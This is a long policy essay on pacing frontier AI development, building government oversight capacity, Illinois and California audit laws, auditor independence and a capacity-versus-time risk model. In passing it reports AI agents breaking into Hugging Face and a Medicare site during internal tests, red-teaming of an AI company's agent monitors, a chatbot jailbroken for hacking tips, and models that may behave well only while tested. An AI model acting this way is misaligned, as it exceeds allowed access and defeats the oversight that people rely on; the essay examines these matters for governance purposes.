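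On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with a more specific promise. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considered this absurdly small. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach extremely dangerous AI. Six waiting periods add up to 84 days, and Anthropic would have to train 26 new models to gain one of the extra years that Amodei wanted. The real gain is probably smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. Amodei did call the period an experiment and a first small step, and practising a 14-day wait may make it easier for the company to wait longer, such as 60 days.

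### Objections from both sides

Opponents of a slowdown usually begin with China. If American companies wait and Chinese ones continue, the world might get general AI at about the same time from a government that shares less information and faces fewer checks. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one country, but it is weaker against a short one, because a country that is eight months ahead can give up four months and still lead. The objection also does not apply to an agreement that both countries can verify, although Carlsmith, like Chatham House, doubts that rivals would show inspectors their secret methods.

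The economic objection to a slowdown is that it could cause a recession, because so much money now depends on rapid progress. That would be a real harm, and Bostrom thought it might also make countries more hostile to each other. But how much investors would lose has no bearing on whether a system is safe, and a slowdown announced in advance would probably hurt them less than a sudden halt after a disaster.

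Other critics think Amodei asked for too little. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought that when Anthropic competes at the frontier to set a good example, it also encourages everyone else to go faster.

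Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much safety research remains to be done. If it needs one or two more years, domestic rules and a modest lead might give American companies most of that time. If it needs ten, no single country can provide that much time, and success depends on international inspectors, who do not yet exist.

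## How fast governments can build capacity to oversee AI

Governments have to recruit and train inspectors before inspections can begin. Britain started doing this for AI earlier than most countries, so its experience is probably the best evidence of how quickly a willing government can do it.

### The British institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models, with an initial £100 million. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He later recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute.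 Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The AI Security Institute had just over 30 technical staff in the spring of 2024 and now has more than 100, as well as policy and operations teams. Its technical staff count is within the wide range that Stein and colleagues' survey implied for testing ten major models a year, although some of the staff do research instead. The institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing projects worth more than £1.5 billion.

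Flexible pay rules helped the institute recruit. A job advert copied by Jobs Radar offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, part of it as a "technical allowance", and places the job outside the usual pay framework for government technologists. Even so, many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some of them call a "tour of duty". The government could afford to pay them more. If 100 technical staff each earned £145,000, their salaries would total £14.5 million, or 22% of the institute's budget.

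Developers let the institute test models before release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but kept it from the public, fearing it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. It also reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network in much less than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker would usually need. Its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

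Test results depend on how much computing power the testers use. In July the institute warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, and that the most informative tests may be expensive (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A body with enough evaluators could therefore still miss a danger because it could not afford to run a test for long enough.

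Labour promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the companies that build the most powerful models, but in May 2026 The New York Times still described the institute as having no regulatory power. The newspaper also reported that the institute's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained, whereas the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if companies explain their safeguards but keep their training methods secret, and in either case the companies decide what to show the institute.

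### What grows quickly and what grows slowly

A government can buy some parts of this capacity within a year or two. It can hire technical staff if it pays them enough, and it can rent computing power almost immediately, though usually from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It can also get access to models without a new law by making testing before release a condition of its contracts with developers.

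Legal authority takes longer, and a public body without it depends on developers' goodwill for access. The table compares how long some governments have taken to build different kinds of oversight capacity.

| What the government wanted | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 30 technical staff | UK, from the announcement of the taskforce | About 1 year |
| 100 technical staff | UK, from the announcement of the taskforce | About 3 years |
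| New supervisors to replace those who quit | American savings banks, after the move to Dallas in 1983 | About 2 years |
| Compulsory audits of frontier developers | Illinois, from the governor's signature to the start of the duty | 18 months |
| Power to demand documents and fine developers | EU, from the proposal of the AI Act | 5 years and 3 months |

Trust also takes time to build. A developer will show an unreleased model only to people it expects to keep secrets, and the public will believe a body's reassuring results only if it has also published unwelcome ones. The British institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, which probably makes developers trust it more and the public trust it less.

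Capacity is easier to destroy than to build. The British institute survived a change of government with a new name, while its American counterpart lost a series of directors and much of its independence. In early 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, cut staff and contracts across the federal government in the name of modernising it. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* concludes that this drained technical capacity, made officials even more wary of experiments and led them to distrust later data-sharing projects. A new administration can hire engineers again within a year or so, but the people it most wants may hesitate to join because of what happened to their predecessors.

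Written procedures give an institute a little protection. One with a fixed term for its director and a legal duty to publish is harder to dismantle quietly than one that depends on a minister's support. Britain's institute has not yet faced a government that wanted to weaken it.

### The AI adoption gap

Overseers could also get more done by using AI themselves, for example to read safety documents or search incident reports. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argued that the US government is adopting AI too slowly. She noted that private-sector job adverts were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and that the Defense Department held 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, which left little for the civilian agencies that would do most of the overseeing.

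Most of the causes she gives are older than AI. Agencies have few technical staff, little money for new systems, old computers, complicated purchasing rules and further legal requirements. Officials get the blame if they try a new tool and it fails, but little reward if it saves money. AI makes an old problem with government data worse, because AI needs well-organised data and agencies' data is often sensitive, scattered across incompatible systems or still on paper.

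Vaintrob expected the gap to widen even if the government's delay stayed the same. Suppose the length of task that AI can handle doubles every six months, and a regulator always uses tools that are a year old. When a developer's tools can handle four-hour tasks, the regulator's can handle one-hour tasks. Two years later, the figures are 64 hours and 16 hours. The gap has grown from three hours to 48, although the ratio is still four to one. The regulator's tools can also handle tasks 16 times as long as before, so a wider gap doesn't necessarily make oversight worse, but it does if companies use AI to produce new models and documents faster than officials can check them.

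Newer evidence is mixed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that adoption had sped up significantly over three years, which is better than Vaintrob feared. But most of it was still concentrated in a few large agencies, and the obstacles were much the same as those she listed.

She described two ways this could end badly. In the first, which she called state capacity collapse, the federal government never catches up and can no longer respond to serious dangers from AI. In the second, it adopts AI slowly until a crisis or a change of priorities, and then rushes. Agencies would then skip tests and have little time to build their own tools. She also expected frontier development to become more concentrated, so agencies would be buying from more powerful companies.

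Governments can rush to deploy AI even without a crisis. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that the latest AI models be deployed within 30 days of their public release. Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, described this order in *The 30-Day problem* and pointed out that existing laws and congressional oversight still apply. She suggested that elected politicians set broad limits and let standing expert bodies make quick technical decisions within them. This would probably work better than either a 30-day deadline or the usual years of procurement, but only where such experts already exist.

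Vaintrob's main remedies are meant to make government adoption of AI both faster and safer. The government could pay technical staff more and hire them faster, let one agency rely on another's approval of a product, and organize its data better. Vaintrob also argues that it should test AI thoroughly where mistakes would be serious and avoid heavy paperwork elsewhere, because agencies tend to drop burdensome safeguards in an emergency, when the safeguards are most needed.

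She also wanted people outside the federal government to prepare for her two bad scenarios. If the government becomes ineffective, private auditors or institutions in countries such as Britain could take over some of its work, and safety specialists could work directly with AI companies. For a sudden rush, she proposed teams of experts who could join agencies at short notice and tools that agencies could adopt quickly.

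A reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* on the forum LessWrong objected that agencies would still have to adopt these tools during the crisis, and that getting several levels of approval, purchasing the tools and training staff might take as long as building them. This is a strong objection to tools that nobody in government has seen before, but a weaker one to the expert teams if agencies sign the agreements and carry out the security checks in advance. Annual exercises with the experts and their tools would reveal many of the remaining delays before a crisis.

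### Overseers that depend on the firms' own tools

An agency that runs most of its work on one developer's AI will find it harder to punish that developer. An order to withdraw an unsafe model could stop the agency's own work for weeks. Even the Defense Department, which had other suppliers, allowed up to six months to phase out Claude after banning it. Vaintrob warned that companies could use their position as suppliers to escape oversight, and that this danger grows as agencies automate more and have fewer suppliers to choose from.

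The AI tools that regulators use may also be biased. If a regulator uses a developer's model to check that developer's safety reports, and the model subtly favours its maker, whether from deliberate training or by accident, the regulator may miss problems and have no way to notice. Checking the reports with a rival's model would help, but all the leading models could share some faults.

Vaintrob suggested separating officials who buy AI from those who regulate it. A regulator could also keep an open-weight model on its own computers and retain enough skilled staff to check a sample of the work by hand. The British institute writes many of its own testing tools and publishes them, so other governments can use them without asking a developer. These precautions are fairly easy to take while an agency is still choosing its tools, but much harder once it has dismissed the people who could do the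 work without those tools.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Governments can also have private auditors do part of the work. Illinois became the first state to require frontier developers to hire them when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, each must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

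The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on site.

The audit checks whether the developer obeyed the law, which includes following its own framework, and whether its internal controls work. The framework has to cover ten subjects, such as how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, but the law sets no maximum level of risk. A developer with a lax framework could follow it and pass the audit.

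After a bad audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days and send the copy to the state. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, and officials have a legal right to see only the redacted version. The attorney general can sue over violations, and penalties run up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audit rules do not prohibit a developer from releasing a model after a bad report.

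The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it defines them narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare statistics site. Those break-ins would probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

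California would have had compulsory audits sooner, from January 2026, if Newsom had not vetoed the California Legislature's *SB 1047*. Instead he signed two milder laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how it will recognise "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven skill in assessing AI risks. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any developer to use one. A developer that does may pay the organisation at market rates, and a court may take an audit into account when someone sues over harm from AI. The state can stop recognising an organisation that misleads it or has a serious conflict of interest, but a developer does not have to act on a bad assessment.

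Earlier versions of the bill gave developers more reason to volunteer for certification. If a recognised body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Ball's plan for private governance includes a similar legal protection. Legislators dropped the presumption, which weakened the incentive to volunteer but left victims with a better chance of winning in court.

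The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, they must join a public register before carrying out any audit needed to comply with state law. Under the rules described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check their own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter under audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence standards instead.

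The California Chamber of Commerce called SB 813 premature because nobody had yet agreed on standards for judging AI auditors, Citizen Portal reported. The final timetable partly addresses this objection, since the criteria are due a year before the register opens. A bigger limitation is that California's frontier law, SB 53, does not require an audit. Unless that changes, the register may have little effect on frontier developers.

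### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside AI companies had at least one small precedent. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. This work required access that an outsider who sees only a finished model does not have.

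Close reading can also show how much evidence supports a safety claim. Anthropic argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) pointed out that the model had become too good for most of the relevant tests to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The conclusion may still have been right, but the survey was small and the respondents had a stake in the result.

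Embedded evaluators could have been useful at OpenAI, where up to 54 days passed before anyone noticed the Medicare break-in. But if evaluators are there by invitation, the developer can ask them to leave. An evaluator who stays for years may also make friends there and start to see problems as the staff do. Moving evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, but they would know less about each company's systems.

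The schemes compare as follows:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer | Usually the developer | The audited company, while auditors pay to register | Varies; METR has usually relied on donations |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The audited company, from the register | The developer |
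| After a bad finding | The developer publishes a redacted report, and the state can sue over violations | No compulsory step | The auditor tells the company how to fix the faults | The evaluator publishes what its agreement with the developer allows |
| Start | January 2028 | Rules due by January 2028 | January 2029 | Under way on a small scale |

### Auditors paid by those they judge

In all four schemes the developer chooses who judges it. Credit rating worked this way before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that wanted to sell mortgage securities could ask several agencies what rating they would give, then hire and pay the one whose answer it liked. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities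 it gave that rating that year.

The agencies also used poor statistical models, and few people expected house prices to fall nationwide, so some of these ratings would have been wrong whoever paid for them. An older episode better isolates the effect of payment. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, but the timing is good evidence that payment influenced them.

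The most useful test comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that under this system auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of the measurements to check their reports. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories polluted less.

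The experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Smoke from a chimney is also much easier to measure than the risk that an AI system might escape control. Still, the experiment suggests that Illinois has fixed only part of the problem. An auditor there cannot earn more this year by giving a favorable report, but it can still lose next year's contract by giving an unfavorable one. With only about five frontier developers in the country, each contract would be a large share of the market.

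Illinois could adopt Gujarat's approach to auditing fairly easily. Levi and colleagues note that the state may already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. If legislators let the state pay auditors from those fees, it could also assign auditors to developers.

### Safeguards against influence

Officials and auditors may also treat a company gently because they hope to work for it. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts who left to join a company they rated had inflated its ratings before moving, but not the ratings of other companies. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had generally enforced the law more aggressively if they later joined firms defending clients against the commission, perhaps to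 show their skill.

A cooling-off period bars people from taking certain jobs for a time after they leave a post. These studies suggest that it should stop auditors from joining a company they have just audited, without banning them from the whole industry. An early draft of AB 1405 did this for 12 months after an audit. The final law only forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit, so they can start negotiating for one as soon as it ends. Neither study tested a cooling-off period directly, but the one on credit analysts is a good reason to restore the 12-month ban.

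Such rules can make recruitment harder, especially for a body that relies on people doing a "tour of duty". Governments could pay former staff while they wait. If 20 people left the British institute each year, paying each of them £145,000 for 12 months would cost £2.9 million, or about 4% of its budget. Rules on shareholdings can cost the individual more. Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the taskforce. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value was expected to reach $900 billion soon.

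Disclosing who paid for an AI audit is cheaper but less reliable. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Those who had to reveal this exaggerated more than those who did not, and the guessers did not correct for it enough. Disclosure will not make an AI audit honest, although journalists and rival developers may read the audit more sceptically than volunteers in an experiment.

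Public testing capacity makes disclosure more useful, because officials can check what a company or auditor has disclosed. The British institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, although the companies have their own safety teams. This is good evidence that a developer's own assurances are not enough, though it does not show that public testers are better than private auditors. In Gujarat, somebody could measure the pollution again, but neither Illinois nor California has yet given anyone the equivalent job for AI. California officials expected an early version of the auditor register to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). For $10 million a year, the state could run a testing team with the same budget as the federal one.

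## Which constraint binds: capacity or time?

Legislators who spend a year and $10 million on a testing team cannot spend the same year and money on slowing AI down. Development economists have long studied a similar choice. A poor country usually needs better schools, roads, courts and banks at once, but its government can improve only a few of them.

### How economists look for a binding constraint

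In *Growth Diagnostics* (2005), Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco advised governments to look for the constraint that most holds back growth instead of working through long lists of reforms. For each distortion in an economy, they defined λ as the welfare gain from reducing it slightly, ignoring any effect on other distortions. The full gain from a reform also includes those side effects, which can add to λ or reduce it. For example, a country with tariffs on both steel and cars might lose by cutting only the steel tariff, because cheaper steel would draw more workers and capital into a car industry that is already too large.

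Side effects are hard to predict, so the three economists would start with the largest λ, because side effects are least likely to cancel out that gain. The binding constraint is the one whose removal brings the largest gain for the effort it takes, and it need not be the biggest distortion. A country might tax foreign loans very heavily and gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax, because its firms have nothing worth investing in.

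Nobody can observe λ directly, but there are three useful tests.

- **People should put a high value on relief.** Brazil and El Salvador both saved little and grew slowly after major reforms. In 1998 Brazil's overnight interest rate was more than 30% after inflation, whereas El Salvador's banks had more money than they could lend at home. Savings were therefore scarce in Brazil but not in El Salvador.
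- **Outcomes should move when the constraint moves.** Brazil grew when foreigners were willing to lend and slowed when they were not. In El Salvador, emigrants began sending home much more money, and investment did not rise.
- **People should try to work around the constraint.** The Dominican Republic grew quickly for over a decade after only modest reforms. Hausmann and his colleagues thought it had found a way around its binding constraint. A banking crisis ended the boom in 2002, which suggested to them that weak institutions matter more as a country grows.

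These tests can mislead. McCulloch and Zileviciute (2016), in *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?*, asked how far a shortage of electricity shows up in high average prices. If a government keeps the price low, the shortage may show up as blackouts instead. According to an article on the Inter-American Development Bank's blog, the method seldom produces priorities, because almost anything can look like a major constraint in some context. The same could easily happen with AI, where everyone can name something in short supply.

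### An illustrative model

The following model comes from no published source and its numbers are invented. It shows how the answer depends on the way capacity and time combine. Let

S = 1 − exp(−*GT*/*k*)

where S is the chance of getting through the most dangerous period of AI development without a catastrophe. *G* is the capacity of public overseers, from 0 (nobody checks anything) to 1 (they find and correct dangers as fast as anyone could). *T* is the number of months between the first dangerous systems and systems that nobody could correct. The difficulty of the job is *k*, the number of months that perfect overseers would need to cut the chance of catastrophe to about 37%.

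If *G* = 0.3, *T* = 12 and *k* = 6, then *GT*/*k* is 0.6 and *S* is about 45%. Increasing either capacity or time by 10% raises *S* to 48%. Equal percentage increases always have equal effects because the formula multiplies capacity by time, so the binding constraint depends on which is easier to increase. One extra month has the same effect as raising capacity from 0.3 to 0.325. If governments can raise capacity that much with less effort than it takes to delay AI by a month, capacity binds.

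More capacity might also increase the time available, since a government that can check whether companies are obeying a pause can make the pause last longer. Suppose *T* = 9 + 10*G*, which still gives 12 months at the start. Ten percent more capacity then raises *S* to 49%.

The table adds two other ways of combining capacity and time. Perhaps only the scarcer one counts, as when evaluators have plenty of time but no access to the models. Or perhaps more of one can make up for less of the other, so slow overseers with many months do as well as fast ones with few. All versions start at 45.1%.

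| How capacity and time combine | 10% more capacity | 10% more time | 10% less capacity and 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| They multiply | 48.3% | 48.3% | 44.8% |
| They multiply, and capacity buys time | 49.2% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| Only the scarcer counts, and capacity is scarcer | 48.3% | 45.1% | 41.7% |
| Only the scarcer counts, and time is scarcer | 45.1% | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| Each can replace the other | 46.7% | 46.7% | 45.1% |

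The last column covers a delay that comes with weaker institutions. If capacity and time multiply, a 10% loss of capacity slightly outweighs a 10% gain in time, because 0.9 × 1.1 is 0.99. If only time is scarce, the lost capacity does no harm.

Multiplying capacity by time is probably the most realistic of these models. Overseers with no capacity achieve nothing however long they have, so time cannot fully replace capacity. Extra months usually help a small team somewhat, so it is rare for only one of the two to matter. The last two steps of a real delay might differ from the first, though, because once a team has finished every test it knows how to run, more time helps little until somebody invents better tests.

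### When faster progress lowers the total risk

The model assumes that more time is always safer. But *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) showed that slower technological progress can increase the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

Let *A* be the level of technology and δ(*A*) the yearly risk of catastrophe at that level. Adding up the risk over all time gives

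X = ∫ δ(*A*) d*t* = ∫ δ(*A*)/*Ȧ* d*A*

where *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology passes through each level. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). Because speed is in the denominator, moving faster through a dangerous level means less total risk. If a dangerous stage carries a risk of 1% a year, spending 20 years there gives an 18% chance of catastrophe, and spending ten years there gives 9.5%. If technology stops at a level with any risk at all, catastrophe is certain eventually.

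This result assumes that the yearly risk depends only on technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave a counterexample in which safety also depends on policies and tools that improve with time, regardless of technology. The risk at time *t* is *A* × (1 + *t*)^(−2), where the second factor represents these improvements. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, X is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the same improvements are too slow to keep X finite, and the chance of survival is zero.

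That counterexample is close to what people fear about AI and government. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model describes the opposite case, in which a government responds well. A planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk rises at first and later falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. Faster growth then brings the safe period forward. This requires the value of extra consumption to fall quickly enough as people get richer, but it doesn't require the planner to care much about the distant future.

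Speed helps only a little in their example. They set today's risk at 0.1% a year and economic growth at 2%, which gives a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden jump of ten years' progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Everything so far concerns state risk, which comes from having a technology. Transition risk comes from developing it, for example by switching on a new AI system whose behaviour nobody can predict. If the yearly transition risk is proportional to *Ȧ*^ζ, the total transition risk from reaching a given level of technology is proportional to *Ȧ*^(ζ − 1). At ζ = 1, the speed of development doesn't directly affect this total. At ζ = 2, developing technology twice as fast doubles it, perhaps because people who run several experiments at once have less chance to learn from one before starting another. A good policy response could still offset some of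 the increase.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about speeding up all technology in balance. It does not show whether to speed up AI while biosecurity, safety research and legislatures continue at their usual pace. Some readers have drawn a much simpler lesson. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, took a later version of the work as showing that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." That version's abstract does say that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

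Their assumption about policy is also very generous. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that an early version treated policy on existential risk as a single decision by the whole world to maximise welfare. Real governments compete, and companies lobby them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world in which AI does not reduce existential risk and the danger rises with consumption, so faster growth makes extinction more likely.

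McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, weighed delay much as Carlsmith did, and expected delay to lower the total risk only if AI is more dangerous than all the other threats that superintelligence could reduce. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests avoiding the trade-off where possible, just as a government can cut taxes to encourage growth while subsidising renewable energy to limit climate change. This requires a policy that reduces the danger without slowing everything else, and somebody able to carry it out.

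### The case for capacity first

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argued that governments should prepare to regulate AI without yet regulating it heavily. They assumed that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution might arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody knows how best to govern it. They also assumed that it will eventually need some governance, and that competent institutions take a long time to build. Governments should therefore start now, they argued, with reporting duties, whistleblower protection, testing before release, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. They expected these measures to burden AI companies very little and taxpayers to bear most of the cost.

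Their argument about long lead times is the strongest part. Suppose a government in the illustrative model can double its capacity from 0.3 to 0.6 at a steady rate over 18 months. The chance of avoiding catastrophe then depends on when it starts:

| | 12 months of time | 24 months of time |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity stays at 0.3 | 45% | 70% |
| Building starts with the first dangerous systems | 55% | 86% |
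| Building starts a year before them | 68% | 90% |

Starting to build capacity a year early helps almost as much as a 12-month delay with no capacity building (68% against 70%), and the government can do it without stopping anyone's research.

Caleb Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, added in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that nobody knows which rules to write. His example was whether developers should include AI safety papers in the text that models learn from. Two or three years ago, safety researchers generally wanted the papers included so that models would understand what people want. Many now want them left out because they could teach a model how to evade safeguards. A law based on the earlier view would have been a mistake, but a competent institution could have changed its position.

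Watney estimated that the American testing centre would need about $84 million a year to carry out the administration's own AI plan, over eight times its current budget. He also proposed an "observatory" that would use large amounts of computing power to find out how dangerous the best models could be if someone pushed them to their limits. That capacity would give society more time to strengthen its defences before ordinary criminals could push the models as far.

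The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommended a similar policy, though their forecast was very different. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories even after the technology worked. They expected AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work and regulators already limit what organisations may do. That would give governments time to respond. They wanted more technical expertise in government, better reporting of incidents and stronger defences throughout society. They opposed restricting powerful AI to a few approved organisations, which they thought would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if the restrictions failed.

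Their forecast is persuasive for harms that depend on widespread use, such as bad automated decisions in hospitals. It is less reassuring about frontier developers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a developer's internal tests, so the slow spread of AI through the economy did not delay them.

Capacity-first policies are useful under almost any forecast. Their main weakness is that a capable institution may still fail to act. Winter and Bullock thought optimists and pessimists should agree on building capacity and argue later about how to use it. But an AI company that expects to lose that argument has a good reason to oppose the institution now.

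### The case for time first

Some people think institutions cannot catch up at the present pace of AI development, however hard governments try. Aguirre and Lifland both want to stop or slow frontier development for reasons like this. Britain's institute is probably the best-supported of its type, and most governments have done far less than Britain. It roughly tripled its technical staff in two years, but even on METR's slowest trend, the tasks AI can handle would become 13 times as long in that time.

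Overseers don't need 13 times the staff to test a model that can do tasks 13 times as long, and they can use AI in their own work. But longer tasks take longer to check, and a more capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A team that knows how to test today's models may have to develop new methods for next year's.

Delay also makes any existing capacity more effective. In the table above, an extra 12 months raises the chance of success by 25 points if the government builds no capacity and by 31 points if it starts building when the first dangerous systems appear. A slowdown could also let safety research catch up, which better inspectors cannot achieve by themselves. These are strong reasons to want more time, even if one agrees with everything Winter and Bullock recommend.

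The difficulty is that somebody has to enforce a slowdown. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, listed what a regulator would have to observe under several proposals:

- To enforce a pause, it must know that no computing power is training or improving models.
- To make companies spend a minimum share of computing power on safety, it must be able to tell safety research from other research.
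- To make them do AI research with older models, it must know which model each research team is using.
- To cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, it must measure the risk itself, or trust an outside assessor who can.

Hardly any government could do these things reliably today. Slowing AI development to gain time therefore requires building some capacity first, unless companies slow down voluntarily. A full pause on large training runs is the simplest rule and probably requires the least capacity, because such runs use enormous data centres that are hard to hide.

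### The case for will first

A government may have both capacity and time but not use them. In the illustrative model, *G* could be defined as a government's capacity multiplied by the share of it the government is willing to use. A government with a capacity of 0.6 that uses half of it would then have the same *G* as one with a capacity of 0.3 that uses all of it.

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Anton Leicht expected serious measures on superintelligence to become politically possible only after general AI was in wide use and had begun to disrupt people's lives. He assumed that at least a few years would probably pass between that point and superintelligence. He thought detailed plans for superintelligence made before then would mostly be misdirected, because too little was known about the systems or the governments that would face them.

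Leicht saw reasons not to wait for the disruption. Voters who had lost their jobs might demand crude bans, and countries without access to the best AI might feel threatened enough to start a war. A shock might also "come too late" for governments to build the capacity to act. He therefore recommended work on employment, fair access to AI across countries, and politicians' understanding of the technology, so that governments make better decisions once they are ready to act.

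Watney also expected long periods of inaction and sudden bursts of legislation. Within a year of the Soviet Union launching the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States created NASA, the research agency now called DARPA, and an education funding programme. He wanted experts to have draft laws ready for a similar moment in AI, because otherwise Congress might pass whatever text the industry had prepared.

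If Leicht and Watney are right about these bursts of political will, a lack of will now is a poor reason to postpone building capacity, because hiring the necessary staff takes years and will can rise within a week. Suppose a disaster makes a government willing to use all the capacity it has, with 12 months left. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 33% if its capacity is 0.2 and 70% if its capacity is 0.6.

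The argument that political will must come first is stronger where governments are refusing cheap improvements. Watney blamed the American centre's small budget mostly on inertia, other priorities and a lack of public attention. More plans for the centre would not solve those problems, but voters or a few determined members of Congress might.

### If safety is an unsolved technical problem

Excellent regulators with plenty of time might still fail because nobody knows how to make a superhuman system safe. In the illustrative model, this corresponds to a large *k*. If *k* is 60 instead of 6, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 45% to 6%, and doubling capacity raises it only to 11%. Safety research would then be the binding constraint, and extra time would help mainly by giving researchers longer to reduce *k*.

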